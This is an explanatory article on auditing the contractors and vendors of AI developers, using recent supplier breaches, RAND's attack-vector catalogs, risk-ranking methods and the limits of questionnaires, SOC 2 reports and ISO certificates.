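# Security audits of AI developers' contractors and vendors

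## What suppliers hold and what an audit of them is

In a security audit of a supplier, an examiner checks how well an outside firm protects what its customer has entrusted to it. The examiner sets criteria beforehand, gathers evidence such as account lists, access logs and the behavior of live systems, and checks it against the criteria without relying on the supplier's word alone. Banks and government agencies have long audited their contractors this way. Companies that develop large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, need these audits because so much of their work happens on other firms' machines. Outside firms write and grade training data, rent out computers, test models before release, and run the chat and code-storage services that researchers use. The word "supplier" covers all of these firms, as well as volunteers who maintain free software used in training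 runs.

### What each kind of supplier can reach

A developer has several things worth stealing. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Other targets include source code, training data, unreleased models, customer records, and credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program into a system. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, warns that policymakers tend to focus on one of these at a time, training data around 2017 and weights more recently, and overlook the rest. It is easy to make the same mistake with suppliers, since hardly any of them hold everything and the less prominent ones can hold a lot.

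Data vendors, which recruit people to write, label or grade training data, are the suppliers most particular to AI. Mercor, which confirmed a breach in 2026, hires specialists in fields from medicine to literature and counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Other vendors build imitations of office programs such as Excel to produce training data. Besides the data itself, data vendors hold data selection criteria, labeling protocols and training strategies, according to The Next Web (2026), which notes that a competitor can replicate a dataset more easily than a training method. A vendor that serves three rivals at once may hold all of this for each of them. The Information reports that individual research teams, and sometimes single researchers, often sign their own contracts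 with data vendors, while OpenAI runs such deals through a central team. A developer's security staff may therefore be unaware of some of its data vendors.

Outside testers check models for dangerous abilities and security flaws, often before release, so they have access to unreleased models. A few specialist firms test for several developers. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at all three companies involved the same firm.

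Cloud and model-hosting firms come closest to holding the models themselves. Fireworks AI hosts models for other companies, and its *Data security* page lists what it stores for them: models, datasets, and adapters, which are small add-on files of weights that fit a model to a particular task. Fireworks encrypts all of it, but the page offers customers no way to hold the encryption keys themselves. This kind of encryption protects well against someone who steals a disk, but much less against an intruder who has taken over an account that the hosting firm's systems trust. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that intruders got into Fireworks twice in October 2026, the second time through a cloud provider that Fireworks rented machines from. The intruders took billing records, credentials and datasets, and for some customers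 what the company called "incomplete models".

Analytics firms hold data about the developer's customers. In November 2025, an attacker copied a dataset from Mixpanel. ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for 'swift move' in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* reports that it included the names and email addresses of people with accounts on OpenAI's developer platform, their approximate locations, and details of their browsers. OpenAI said the attacker got no chats, passwords, keys or payment details. Few supplier breaches are milder, but a list of developers and their email addresses is still useful to someone writing fraudulent emails.

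Collaboration tools such as Slack, GitHub and Notion hold researchers' discussions and much of the source code. Staffing firms may store very little data, but the people they place work inside the developer's offices and systems. Cleaners have access to the offices too. Attackers who posed as overnight janitors at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank installed devices that recorded keystrokes, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

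Unlike all of these, software projects usually have no contract with the developer and receive nothing from it, but their code runs inside the developer's systems. Outside software that a program needs to run is called a "dependency". The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) gives the example of a tampered dependency that silently alters training data.

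Suppliers of every kind hold credentials. Braintrust, which makes software that companies use to evaluate AI models, stored its customers' keys to those models. SecurityWeek reported that after an intrusion in May 2026, Braintrust advised all customers to replace their keys. A leak that involved no supplier shows how much access one key can give. An employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left a key in a public code repository. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025), the key gave access to at least 60 private models, some of them unreleased. A firm that scans for such leaks warned the employee on March 2, but the key still worked on April 30. Anyone who found it could put questions to the models, which is a serious exposure but falls well short of copying the weights.

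### Why weights and insights leak differently

The fullest public work on how thieves might get at these assets comes from RAND, an American research organization. Its report on model weights, RAND (2024), noted that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, which makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. Kimi K2, a model that Fireworks AI has offered to customers, has one trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the file is two terabytes, which would take nearly two days to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second, but under half an hour over one a hundred times faster. Size therefore helps only where someone limits and monitors outgoing traffic.

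Weights are also easier to defend because few people need to read them. Staff and testers mostly need a model's answers, which an interface can return without releasing the file. By the second of RAND's five security levels, a developer keeps its weights only on servers, not on laptops.

No such rule can work for insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), describes knowledge scattered across code, design documents, slides, chat messages and people's heads. It ranges from training systems with tens of thousands of lines of code to ideas that fit in a few sentences. Experts at a workshop for the report thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The report found no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it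 is to steal, so a developer cannot count on its best ideas being hard to steal.

Anyone with the computers to run stolen weights can use them immediately, but they are a single model that becomes outdated. A stolen technique is worth little to a thief without computing power, data and engineers, but it can be worth more than any single model to a well-equipped rival, because it improves every model the rival trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

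An auditor's checks depend on what the supplier holds. At a hosting firm that stores weights, the auditor can count the copies, list the accounts that can read them and check the limits on outgoing traffic. A data vendor may hold no weights. RAND's definition of an insight excludes raw datasets but includes methods of choosing and cleaning data, so a labeling guide that reveals such a method probably qualifies while the finished labels do not. Several hundred contractors may have that guide in their inboxes. Protecting it requires finding out who received it, on what devices, and what they did with it when the project ended.

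### Vendors as a way in

Both RAND reports catalog attack vectors, which are single techniques that bring a thief closer to the goal and that real operations combine. The 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 vectors in nine categories, and attackers had already used the great majority of them somewhere. The 2026 report keeps the nine categories and lists 44 vectors, six of them new. Five of the new vectors concern people and the information they reveal: looking over a shoulder at a screen, drawing an employee out in conversation, former employees, surveillance from inside the building, and surveillance from outside it. The sixth is planting training data that makes the finished model reveal insights.

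Both catalogs list "vendors with access to information" as an attack vector. Anyone who breaks into a supplier that holds a developer's data gets that data, even if the two companies' networks aren't connected. The 2024 report includes firms with constant access, such as GitHub or the vendor of a security tool that reads all the code, and specialists hired for one job, such as consultants who configure servers or manage cloud spending.

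RAND offers two precedents. In the first, hackers based in China breached the US Office of Personnel Management with a credential they had stolen from a subcontractor. The breach affected tens of millions of background-check forms filled in by people seeking security clearances. The second is Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to the Yahoo News report RAND relies on, the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB stick, and broke into five vendors in the process.

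An audit can address a subcontractor's stolen login by listing the accounts that suppliers hold and checking whether a stolen password is enough to use them. It may miss a front company, which is set up to pass inspection and may well have its paperwork in order. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list fronts separately in their catalog and associate complex operations of this kind with the best-resourced state attackers. Stuxnet is a precedent for getting in through a supplier, but not for theft, because its purpose was sabotage.

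The supplier breaches of 2026 look much more like the personnel agency's breach. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area the two companies used to share data, and Fireworks exposed the key. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that the attacker used it to copy records of coding sessions, most of them from 2025, found unredacted credentials in some, and used those to enter more of Cursor's systems. None of this required a state's resources. The experts in RAND's 2026 study rated exposed credentials, faulty configurations, former employees and tampered software as feasible openings even for the weakest class of attacker, roughly one person with several days and up to $1,000. That is a good reason to audit suppliers, since an ordinary audit can look for exposed keys and faulty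 configurations.

### Five kinds of examination

A supplier that advertises "an audit" may mean one of several things, which differ mostly in who does the work and for whom. In the table, a control is any rule, process or technical measure meant to prevent or detect a security failure.

| Examination | What the examiner does | Who does it | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier review | Anything from reading a completed questionnaire to testing on site | The customer's staff, or a firm they hire | The customer |
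| Audit (the stricter form of review) | Checks evidence against stated criteria | The customer's staff, or a firm they hire | The customer, unless the contract says otherwise |
| Attestation | Signs an opinion that stated controls exist, or worked over a period | An independent auditor | The supplier |
| Penetration test | Attacks a system with permission, within agreed limits | Specialist testers | Whoever orders it, most often the supplier |
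| Investigation after an incident | Reconstructs what an intruder did and took | A forensics firm, the supplier's own staff, or an affected customer | The supplier, though customers pay for their own inquiries |

Customers often start a review because something has gone wrong. OpenAI, for example, dropped Mixpanel after the 2025 breach and then announced a review of its other suppliers. A supplier with thousands of customers cannot receive an inspection team from each of them, so it hires one auditor and shows every customer the resulting attestation. This is most often a SOC 2 report, the American accounting profession's standard form for service firms. The arrangement avoids repeated inspections, but the customer is reading an opinion that the supplier commissioned.

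Fireworks AI has advertised SOC 2 compliance and also describes regular penetration tests and logged access for a small number of staff. The two intrusions of October 2026 do not prove any of these claims false, because an attestation covers only the controls a firm has stated, over a past period, and a penetration test covers only the systems the testers had permission to attack.

After the intrusions, Fireworks hired Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Mercor also brought in outside forensics experts, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor while Meta ran its own inquiry, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. A firm can also investigate in-house. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an analysis that the model-sharing platform carried out largely with its own AI tools. Early findings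 deserve caution, whoever produces them. Fireworks at first reported no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models or datasets, but later reported that both had been reached for a limited set of accounts, in an update quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. An investigation follows the intruder's path and may not examine systems the intruder never touched, so a developer that wants to know about those systems still needs an audit.

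### The order of work

An audit has six steps: choose, collect evidence, test, report, repair, and retest. Cursor's lost key can illustrate these steps if one imagines that Cursor audited Fireworks some months before the breach.

Cursor would have chosen to audit Fireworks before a supplier such as a catering firm because Fireworks held a working key to Cursor's data. As evidence, the auditor would have collected a list of every credential Cursor had issued to Fireworks, where Fireworks kept each one, which staff and programs could read it, and when it was last replaced. The auditor would then have used the key to test what a thief could reach, and would have found session records, many of them months old and some containing credentials in plain text. The report would have recorded the finding with its evidence, a severity, an owner and a repair date.

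Cursor would have had to do much of the repair. Fireworks could have stored the key more safely, but only Cursor could limit what the key could access, delete old records and remove credentials from the ones it kept. Audits of suppliers often find faults on the customer's side, and a report addressed only to the supplier will leave those unfixed. At the retest, the auditor would have tried the old key to confirm that it failed, then used the new one to check that it opened only the records Fireworks needed and that those records contained no credentials.

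## Choosing which suppliers to examine

A developer can examine only a few suppliers closely in a year, so it needs a complete list of them and a sensible order in which to examine them. Completing the list can be hard because employees may sign up for outside products themselves. In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, disclosed that an intruder had got into its systems through Context.ai, a maker of AI office tools. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) points out that Vercel was not a customer. At least one Vercel employee had apparently signed up for a Context.ai consumer product with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings seem to have allowed. The intruder appears to have stolen the resulting access token from Context.ai and used it to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, where the company keeps its email and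 documents.

According to Vercel (2026), the intruder then took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into an internal environment, where they decrypted stored settings that Vercel classes as non-sensitive. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* attributes the breach to a "definition gap" rather than a procurement gap. A company that counts only the firms it buys from as suppliers would not have listed Context.ai.

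### Building the list

Most companies start from procurement records, and official guidance encourages this. US federal agencies use *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-161, 2022), published by NIST, the US government's standards institute. The inventory it describes covers "tier one" suppliers, roughly those the organization deals with directly, and lists a contract or order identifier for each. A free tool that an employee adopts has no such identifier. Even paid suppliers can be missing from the central file if research teams sign their own contracts, as some do with data vendors. A developer can fill these gaps from four other kinds of record.

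Payment records are the easiest source for a list of suppliers, because the finance department already has them. Someone exports a year of invoices, company-card charges and expense claims, then removes payees that get neither data nor access. The remaining list often includes small subscriptions that a team bought on a card without telling anyone. It omits free tools and the suppliers' own suppliers.

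Single sign-on lets staff log in to many outside services with one company account, and its records show which services they have used that way. The administrator of an office suite such as Google Workspace can also see which outside applications staff have allowed to read their mail or files, and with what permissions. A search of these applications at Vercel could have found Context.ai. After the breach, Vercel published the application's identifier and urged other administrators to check for it immediately. The same search is more useful before a breach. Auditors can sort the applications by what they can read and ask who approved the ones that can read everything.

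The developer then lists the credentials it has issued to outsiders, such as keys to cloud storage, tokens for code repositories, guest accounts in chat and remote logins for contractors. Each entry needs to show who holds the credential, what it gives access to, and when somebody last used it. Some holders will be firms whose work ended years ago and who therefore don't appear on recent invoices.

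Network logs can reveal some of the remaining suppliers. They record which outside addresses the company's computers contact, and the security team can match these to known services. Logs are most useful for finding AI tools, because staff often use these tools through personal accounts that bypass single sign-on. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of security incidents, found that 67 percent of users reached AI services from company devices with non-corporate accounts. Source code was the type of data they most often submitted to outside models. At the average company in Verizon's data, more than 15 percent of users had also installed unauthorized AI browser extensions, according to Munera's *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). Logs usually show which services a laptop contacted but not what it sent, and they don't cover researchers' own phones.

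The names in these records won't always match, since a firm may send invoices under its parent company's name and appear in the sign-on records under a product name. Someone has to merge the duplicates and find an employee who can explain what each supplier is for. If nobody can, the developer can cut off the supplier's access and see who reports a problem. The developer also needs a separate inventory of free software packages, drawn from its code.

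### Ranking by reach

The size of a supplier's invoices is a poor guide to what a thief could take, though the largest invoices get the most attention. For example, a hypothetical developer has four suppliers: a labeling firm that grades model answers, an analytics tool that counts visits to the developer's website, a hosting firm that runs its models for customers, and a payroll service.

The developer scores each supplier from 1 to 5 on two scales. Sensitivity is the value of the best thing within the supplier's reach, from 1 for public material to 5 for model weights. Depth is what the supplier can do in the systems that hold it:

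1. receive only what the developer sends
2. read a small part of a system
3. read a whole system
4. copy or change anything in the system
5. run the machines themselves

| Supplier (invented) | Yearly payment | Sensitivity | Depth | Product | Product after tracing access paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling firm | $20 million | 4 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Hosting firm | $8 million | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
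| Payroll service | $300,000 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Analytics tool | $40,000 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

The labeling firm ranks first by payment, but a ranking by reach puts the hosting firm first and the analytics tool last. The payroll service gets a 3 for sensitivity because bank details and home addresses can help someone bribe or impersonate staff.

These first scores treat each supplier as if it stood alone. To find the access paths, the developer draws an arrow wherever a credential held in one place opens another, then follows the arrows from each supplier until they lead nowhere new:

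- Labeling firm → labeling site → grading guides
- Hosting firm → model weights
- Payroll service → staff records
- Analytics tool → key to the hosting account → model weights

The last path exists because an engineer wanted the analytics dashboard to show usage figures from the hosting firm. The engineer gave the analytics tool a key that can copy or change anything in the hosting account, although a key that could only read the usage figures would have been enough. Anyone who breaks into the analytics firm can now download the weights. The firm's sensitivity rises to 5 and its depth to 4, which moves the cheapest supplier from last place to second. Replacing the key with one limited to usage figures would return the firm to last place and take far less work than auditing it.

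Attackers used this kind of path in 2025. Munera recounts that they stole access tokens from Drift, a Salesloft application, and used them to take customers' data from Salesforce, a different supplier. The affected companies included Google and Cisco. A customer that had scored Drift and Salesforce separately would have missed the connection between them.

### The objection to multiplying scores

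The scores multiplied in the table only show order, so their products don't measure risk. A 4 for sensitivity is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. In the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with "Risk Scores"*, Jones, who created a rival method that estimates risk quantitatively, accepts rating things on such scales but rejects multiplying the ratings. The institute promotes his method, so it has an interest in the argument, but the mathematical point is sound.

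Renumbering a scale can change the suppliers' ranking even when nothing about them has changed. Suppose a fifth supplier, an outside tester, has limited access to query an unreleased model. The developer scores it 5 for sensitivity and 2 for depth, for a product of 10, just below the labeling firm's 12. The developer then decides that each step in sensitivity doubles the possible damage, and renumbers that scale 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The tester's product becomes 16 × 2 = 32 and the labeling firm's becomes 8 × 3 = 24, so the tester now ranks higher.

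*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, by the risk analyst Tony Cox (2008), is the best-known critique of tables that combine a rating for how often something happens with a rating for how bad it is. Typical tables can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10 percent. They can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. Where severe harms are rare and mild ones common, the ratings can lead to decisions that are worse than random.

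Suppliers may well fit that last pattern, since a firm that stores weights probably spends more on security than a small analytics company does. The two scales in the example avoid the problem only because they rank what a thief would gain and leave out likelihood, so the developer still has to judge how easily a thief could get in.

People who use scores usually reply that they need a quick and consistent way to decide where to look first. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing ratings with ranges of values and probability distributions. That is reasonable to try for a handful of important suppliers. For several hundred unexamined ones, most of the probabilities would be guesses, and I don't think the extra arithmetic would improve the ranking much.

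The four suppliers in the example can be ranked without multiplying their scores. Once the developer has traced the paths, the hosting firm scores at least as high as the analytics tool on both scales, the analytics tool scores higher than the labeling firm on both, and the labeling firm scores higher than the payroll service on both. Multiplication affects the order only for pairs like the tester and the labeling firm, where each scores higher on one scale. People should decide the order of such pairs by discussing the two suppliers. A rule that overrides the scores also helps, such as examining every supplier with a path to model weights.

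### How often to expect a breach

Suppose a developer has 50 suppliers, and each has a 2 percent chance of a breach in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none has a breach that year is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so the chance of at least one breach is about 64 percent. With 200 suppliers, it would be about 98 percent.

If audits of five suppliers halve the risk at each of them, the chance of at least one breach across all suppliers falls only from 64 to 62 percent. But if those five are the ones that can reach the weights, the chance of a breach among them falls from 9.6 to 4.9 percent. Ranking suppliers is useful because the developer will probably have a supplier breach anyway, but it can make one less likely at the suppliers that can reach the weights.

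The calculation assumes that breaches are independent, but they aren't if suppliers rely on the same sub-supplier (a firm or software project that a supplier itself depends on). Suppose half of each supplier's risk comes from one cloud provider they all use. Each supplier has a 1 percent chance of a breach of its own, and there is a 1 percent chance that an intruder gets into the provider and reaches all 50. Each supplier's total risk is still about 2 percent. The chance of at least one breach drops to 1 − 0.99^51, or about 40 percent, but the chance of ten or more breaches in the same year rises from about one in 20 million to at least one in 100.

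A developer that assumes that breaches are independent will therefore expect them to come steadily, one at a time, and won't prepare for many at once. The Context.ai intrusion may have caused many at once. TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* quotes a statement from Vercel that the intrusion might have affected the application's hundreds of users across many organizations. A data vendor that serves several developers creates the same problem across the industry.

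### What the breach statistics measure

The 2 percent above is an assumption. The best-known measured figure is for something different, the share of breaches that involve a third party. Verizon found third-party involvement in 48 percent of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, using data from October 2024 to November 2025. The figure in the previous edition was 30 percent, double the 15 percent of the year before, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

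Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone unauthorized is confirmed to have received data. Its definition of third-party involvement is much broader than "a supplier got hacked". TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* lists three kinds of case:

- An attacker gets in through a product the victim uses, for example through a flaw in a vendor's software.
- An attacker takes the victim's data from a vendor that stores it.
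- An attacker breaks into a vendor and moves from there into the victim's systems.

An audit of a supplier's access controls is mainly relevant to the last two. The first includes flaws in software that the victim runs and could have patched. Such flaws may account for some of the recent rise, because the share of breaches that began with a software flaw grew from 20 to 31 percent over the same period. So it would be wrong to say that better supplier audits could have prevented half of all breaches.

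The share also varies by industry, from 61 percent in manufacturing to 34 percent in finance and 32 percent in healthcare. Verizon warns that reporting rules and sample sizes affect such comparisons, and its summary has no figure for AI developers. A developer also can't estimate the chance that a particular supplier will have a breach from these shares without knowing how many suppliers had none.

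### What NIST and the SL5 draft ask for

The SR family of controls in SP 800-161 covers how to choose and review suppliers. SR-6 requires an organization to assess the risks from its suppliers and their products, at an interval the organization sets. NIST's guidance suggests judging all suppliers by the same basic factors, so that the organization can compare them with each other and over time. Under the guidance, reviewers should also record their sources and consider how good the information is. The review should cover foreign ownership or influence, and whether the supplier can assess its own subcontractors.

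NIST also calls for giving each supplier in the inventory a criticality level, based on the importance of the program or system that uses it. These levels help a developer find suppliers whose failure would stop important work, but they are less useful for finding suppliers that expose it to theft. The analytics tool in the example would get a low level because it serves a website dashboard, even with a key to the weights. A developer that follows NIST's inventory should add a column for access paths.

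*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., March 2026) is a first draft of what an AI developer would need to reach the highest of RAND's five security levels. It assumes attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Its supplier rules mostly refer back to SP 800-161 but are stricter in places. Where NIST has organizations "consider" common criteria, the draft calls for rigorous, continuous assessment of all suppliers against them. It also asks for a criticality-based inventory of all suppliers, but the control text it reprints still covers only tier one and asks for a contract identifier. An inventory that followed that text could also miss a tool like Context.ai.

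The draft doesn't define "continuous" or set an interval for supplier reviews. Frequent checks help only if someone makes the supplier fix the problems found. Verizon found that third parties took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions in their cloud accounts, so a developer that checked every month without setting repair deadlines could keep finding the same faults.

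The draft's most important measure against theft through a supplier's credentials is its rule that the network holding the most sensitive models have no connection to any outside network. A key stolen from an analytics firm would not give access to that network. The suppliers that still matter are those whose people or products go inside it, including chipmakers, outside engineers and data vendors. The draft would screen the engineers according to their access and require the developer to isolate the data vendors' files and check them for hidden attacks.

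Both documents also recommend using several suppliers for critical products, so that no single failure stops the work. This can raise or lower the risk of theft, depending on the arrangement. If two hosting firms each hold a copy of the weights and each has a 2 percent yearly chance of a breach, the chance that a thief gets into at least one is nearly 4 percent, about double the risk with one firm. The draft also calls for traffic between a developer's sites to pass through two encryption devices from different makers, one after the other, so a thief has to defeat both. If each device had an independent 2 percent chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 0.04 percent, but two devices built around the same flawed chip could fail together.

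## What questionnaires, certificates and direct tests can show

After ranking its suppliers, a developer has to decide how much proof to ask of each one. Sending a questionnaire takes the customer little more effort than writing an email, while a live test can take days of skilled work and needs the supplier's cooperation. The table lists the types of evidence roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What goes in | Who checks it | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
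|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The supplier's own answers, sometimes with documents | Often nobody | What the supplier will state in writing | Whether the answers are true |
| Outside scan or security rating | Whatever is visible from the internet | A rating company | Faults on public-facing systems on the day of the scan | Everything behind a login |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Policies, interviews, samples of records | A certification body that the supplier hires | The supplier runs a security process that meets the standard | The auditor's detailed findings |
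| SOC 2 Type 1 report | A description of a system and its controls | An accounting firm that the supplier hires | The design of the controls was suitable on one date | Whether staff followed them |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The same, plus records from a period of months | An accounting firm that the supplier hires | The controls worked over the period, apart from listed exceptions | Other systems, and faults outside the samples |
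| Penetration test | Live systems, within agreed limits | Specialist testers | An attacker could get in by the routes found | Routes that the testers had no permission, time or skill to try |
| Review of raw records | Full exports of accounts, settings and logs | The customer's examiner | The state of every record in the export | Records missing from the export |
| On-site or live test | Running systems and people at work | The customer's examiner | What happened when the examiner tried something | Other days and other cases |

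This order does not always hold. A careful Type 2 report on the system that holds a developer's data is better evidence than a live test of the supplier's public website.

### Questionnaires

The *Vendor Supply Chain Risk Management (SCRM) Template* (2021) is a free questionnaire from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. A working group of government and industry members wrote it. Suppliers answer most of the main questions with "Yes", "No", "Alternate" or "N/A", then explain their answers in follow-up questions. Many of the questions are good, but the answers are only statements, so a reviewer who wants to confirm them has to know what evidence to request. The table pairs five of the template's questions with evidence that would confirm the answers.

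| Question in the template | Evidence that would confirm the answer |
|---|---|
| "What is the process to remove access to all company documents, applications, assets, etc.?" | A dated list of everyone who left in the past year, beside the time each of their accounts stopped working |
| "Is employee access managed by role?" | An export of every role, its permissions and its members, plus any permissions that individuals hold outside a role |
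| "Are cybersecurity events centrally logged, tracked, and continuously monitored?" | The log entry for a harmless event that the examiner set off, and the name of the person who looked into it |
| "What is the frequency for verifying personnel training compliance?" | Completion dates for everyone with access, contractors included, and a record of what happened to those who missed the deadline |
| "How do you verify that your suppliers are meeting contractual terms and conditions" | The latest review of one sub-supplier that the examiner picks, with its findings and proof of repair |

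Under question 4.1, a supplier with a valid certificate or attestation, such as ISO 27001 or a SOC 2 Type 2 report, may attach a copy and skip the rest of the information security section, including the questions on central logging, training checks and deactivating accounts. Question 4.1 does not require the certificate to cover the service that the customer is buying. A developer that uses the template should let a supplier skip the section only after somebody has read the attached document and confirmed that it covers the right system. CISA describes the template as a first baseline that may need follow-up questions.

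AI developers also fill in questionnaires, because they are suppliers themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) includes OpenAI's answers to the alliance's standard yes/no questions for cloud services. The alliance, an industry body, labels the listing "Level 1", which means it is a self-assessment. Publishing the answers has the advantage of putting any false ones on record, where customers, competitors and regulators can find them.

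### Choosing questions by machine

Large customers collect hundreds or thousands of questions, many of them near-duplicates, and someone has to pick the right ones for each supplier. In February 2026, Nour Eldin, Sellami and colleagues tested a way to automate the choice (*Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*). One of the researchers works for Board of Cyber, which sells supplier-assessment software.

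Ordinary search finds questions on the right topic but can miss their purpose. In the paper's example, "Is there a documented access control policy?" is about paperwork and "Are user access rights reviewed periodically?" is about practice, but a search for either will readily return the other. The researchers therefore used a program to group similar questions, allowing each question to belong to several groups, and had a language model, GPT-5.1, name the themes that each group shared. Those names became labels on the questions. To label a new question without the language model, the program found the most similar labeled questions and copied their most common labels. A search then compared the user's request with the labels instead of the questions' wording.

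The data were 260 real questions from the same family of Cloud Security Alliance questionnaires that OpenAI answered, and 1,050 questions that ChatGPT wrote to imitate questionnaires based on ISO standards. A language model scored the results of three search requests from 0 to 100. Searching by label averaged 75, searching by similarity of meaning 70, and matching words 58. On one of the three requests, about monitoring and incident response, similarity search beat label search 90 to 88. The researchers also asked 25 people, mostly students, to rate the results of a request about backups on a five-point scale. They gave label search 3.95 and similarity search 3.24.

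Labeling questions by group also used 47 percent fewer tokens (the units of text that language models process) and took 37 percent less time than labeling each question separately. The paper reports the savings as 52.9 and 62.7 percent in one passage, but those are roughly the shares of tokens and time still used. Group labeling was less accurate. The automatic judge rated the labels 4.8 out of 5 for correctness when the model labeled every question separately, 3.5 when it labeled groups, and 1.8 when the program copied labels to questions based on a different standard. People rated the copied labels higher, at about 3.7.

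This is weak evidence of a real improvement. There were only three requests, most of the questions were artificial, and the same language model wrote the labels and judged them, which Nour Eldin and colleagues list among the study's limits. Even if the method works as well as the scores suggest, it only produces a better-chosen questionnaire. The researchers name automated answering as future work. If suppliers adopt it, one program could choose the questions and another could answer them without anyone checking an account list.

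### Outside scans and ratings

Security rating companies scan a supplier's public-facing systems without asking it for anything. They look for outdated software, open network ports, expired encryption certificates and leaked passwords, then combine the findings into a grade. The results can contradict a questionnaire because the supplier doesn't write them, and scans are cheap enough to repeat every day.

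Scans can catch serious faults. A firm that searches public code for leaked keys found one that an xAI employee exposed in 2025. But a scanner could not have detected the permissions that a Vercel employee granted to Context.ai, because those were settings inside a private account. Ratings also depend on guessing correctly which internet addresses belong to the supplier, which is hard when the supplier rents machines from a cloud provider that gives the same addresses to someone else a week later. A single bad finding with an address and a date is more useful than the overall grade, because the developer can send it to the supplier and ask for an explanation.

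### ISO 27001 certificates

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A firm that follows it defines a scope, assesses the risks within that scope, chooses controls, checks its own work and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists 93 possible controls, and the firm records in a "statement of applicability" which of them it uses and why it left out the others.

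An outside certification body first reads the firm's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether staff follow the documented process. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year in between. The customer usually sees only the certificate, which is a page or two long. arc42's *SOC 2*, a reference page for software designers, notes that a SOC 2 examination produces a report for customers to read instead of a certificate.

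An ISO certificate is better evidence than a Type 1 report that people follow their own rules, because only the ISO auditor checks this. The certificate still ranks lower in the table because the customer can see so little of what the auditor examined. A developer can partly make up for this by asking for the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability. If a data vendor's certificate covers its head office but not the site where contractors grade answers, it provides very little evidence about how well the grading guides are protected.

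### What goes into a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, or AICPA, sets the rules for SOC 2 reports. Blanco-Best (2022), in *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, an AICPA document, lists what a Type 2 report contains:

- a description of the system that provides the service
- a signed statement by the supplier's management that the description is accurate, that the design of the controls was suitable, and that they worked throughout the period
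- the auditor's opinion on those same points
- the auditor's tests and their results

A Type 1 report gives limited assurance, the accounting firm Armanino explains, because the auditor reviews the design of the controls as of one date and does not test whether they work. The report could describe a well-designed rule for closing former employees' accounts even if the firm had never closed one.

The criteria come in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and correctly), confidentiality and privacy. According to KPMG, the supplier's management picks the categories, the type of report and the period, and decides whether to include sub-suppliers. The auditor then uses the criteria in those categories to judge whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the supplier met its own commitments to customers. If a data vendor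 never promised to delete a developer's grading guides at the end of a project, an auditor may have no reason to test whether it does. According to Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019), the AICPA's rules have since 2018 required the description to disclose the main commitments, as well as certain kinds of security incidents and other system failures. A customer can start with those two disclosures.

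### Reading a SOC 2 report

A developer that wants to know whether its unpublished grading guides are safe with a labeling firm should first check that the labeling firm's Type 2 report includes an opinion from an independent accounting firm. In Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, an auditor recalls a "SOC 2" that a client's supplier had put together itself. It had a management statement, a system description and a list of controls, but no auditor's opinion.

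An "unqualified" opinion from the auditor is favorable and means that the description was fair and that the controls were suitable and worked. CohnReznick's *SOC report FAQs* describes a "modified" opinion as one where the auditor found significant exceptions, and an "adverse" opinion as one that reports a material failure. An auditor who couldn't get enough evidence gives no opinion. Reviewers should also check the auditor's name, for reasons explained below.

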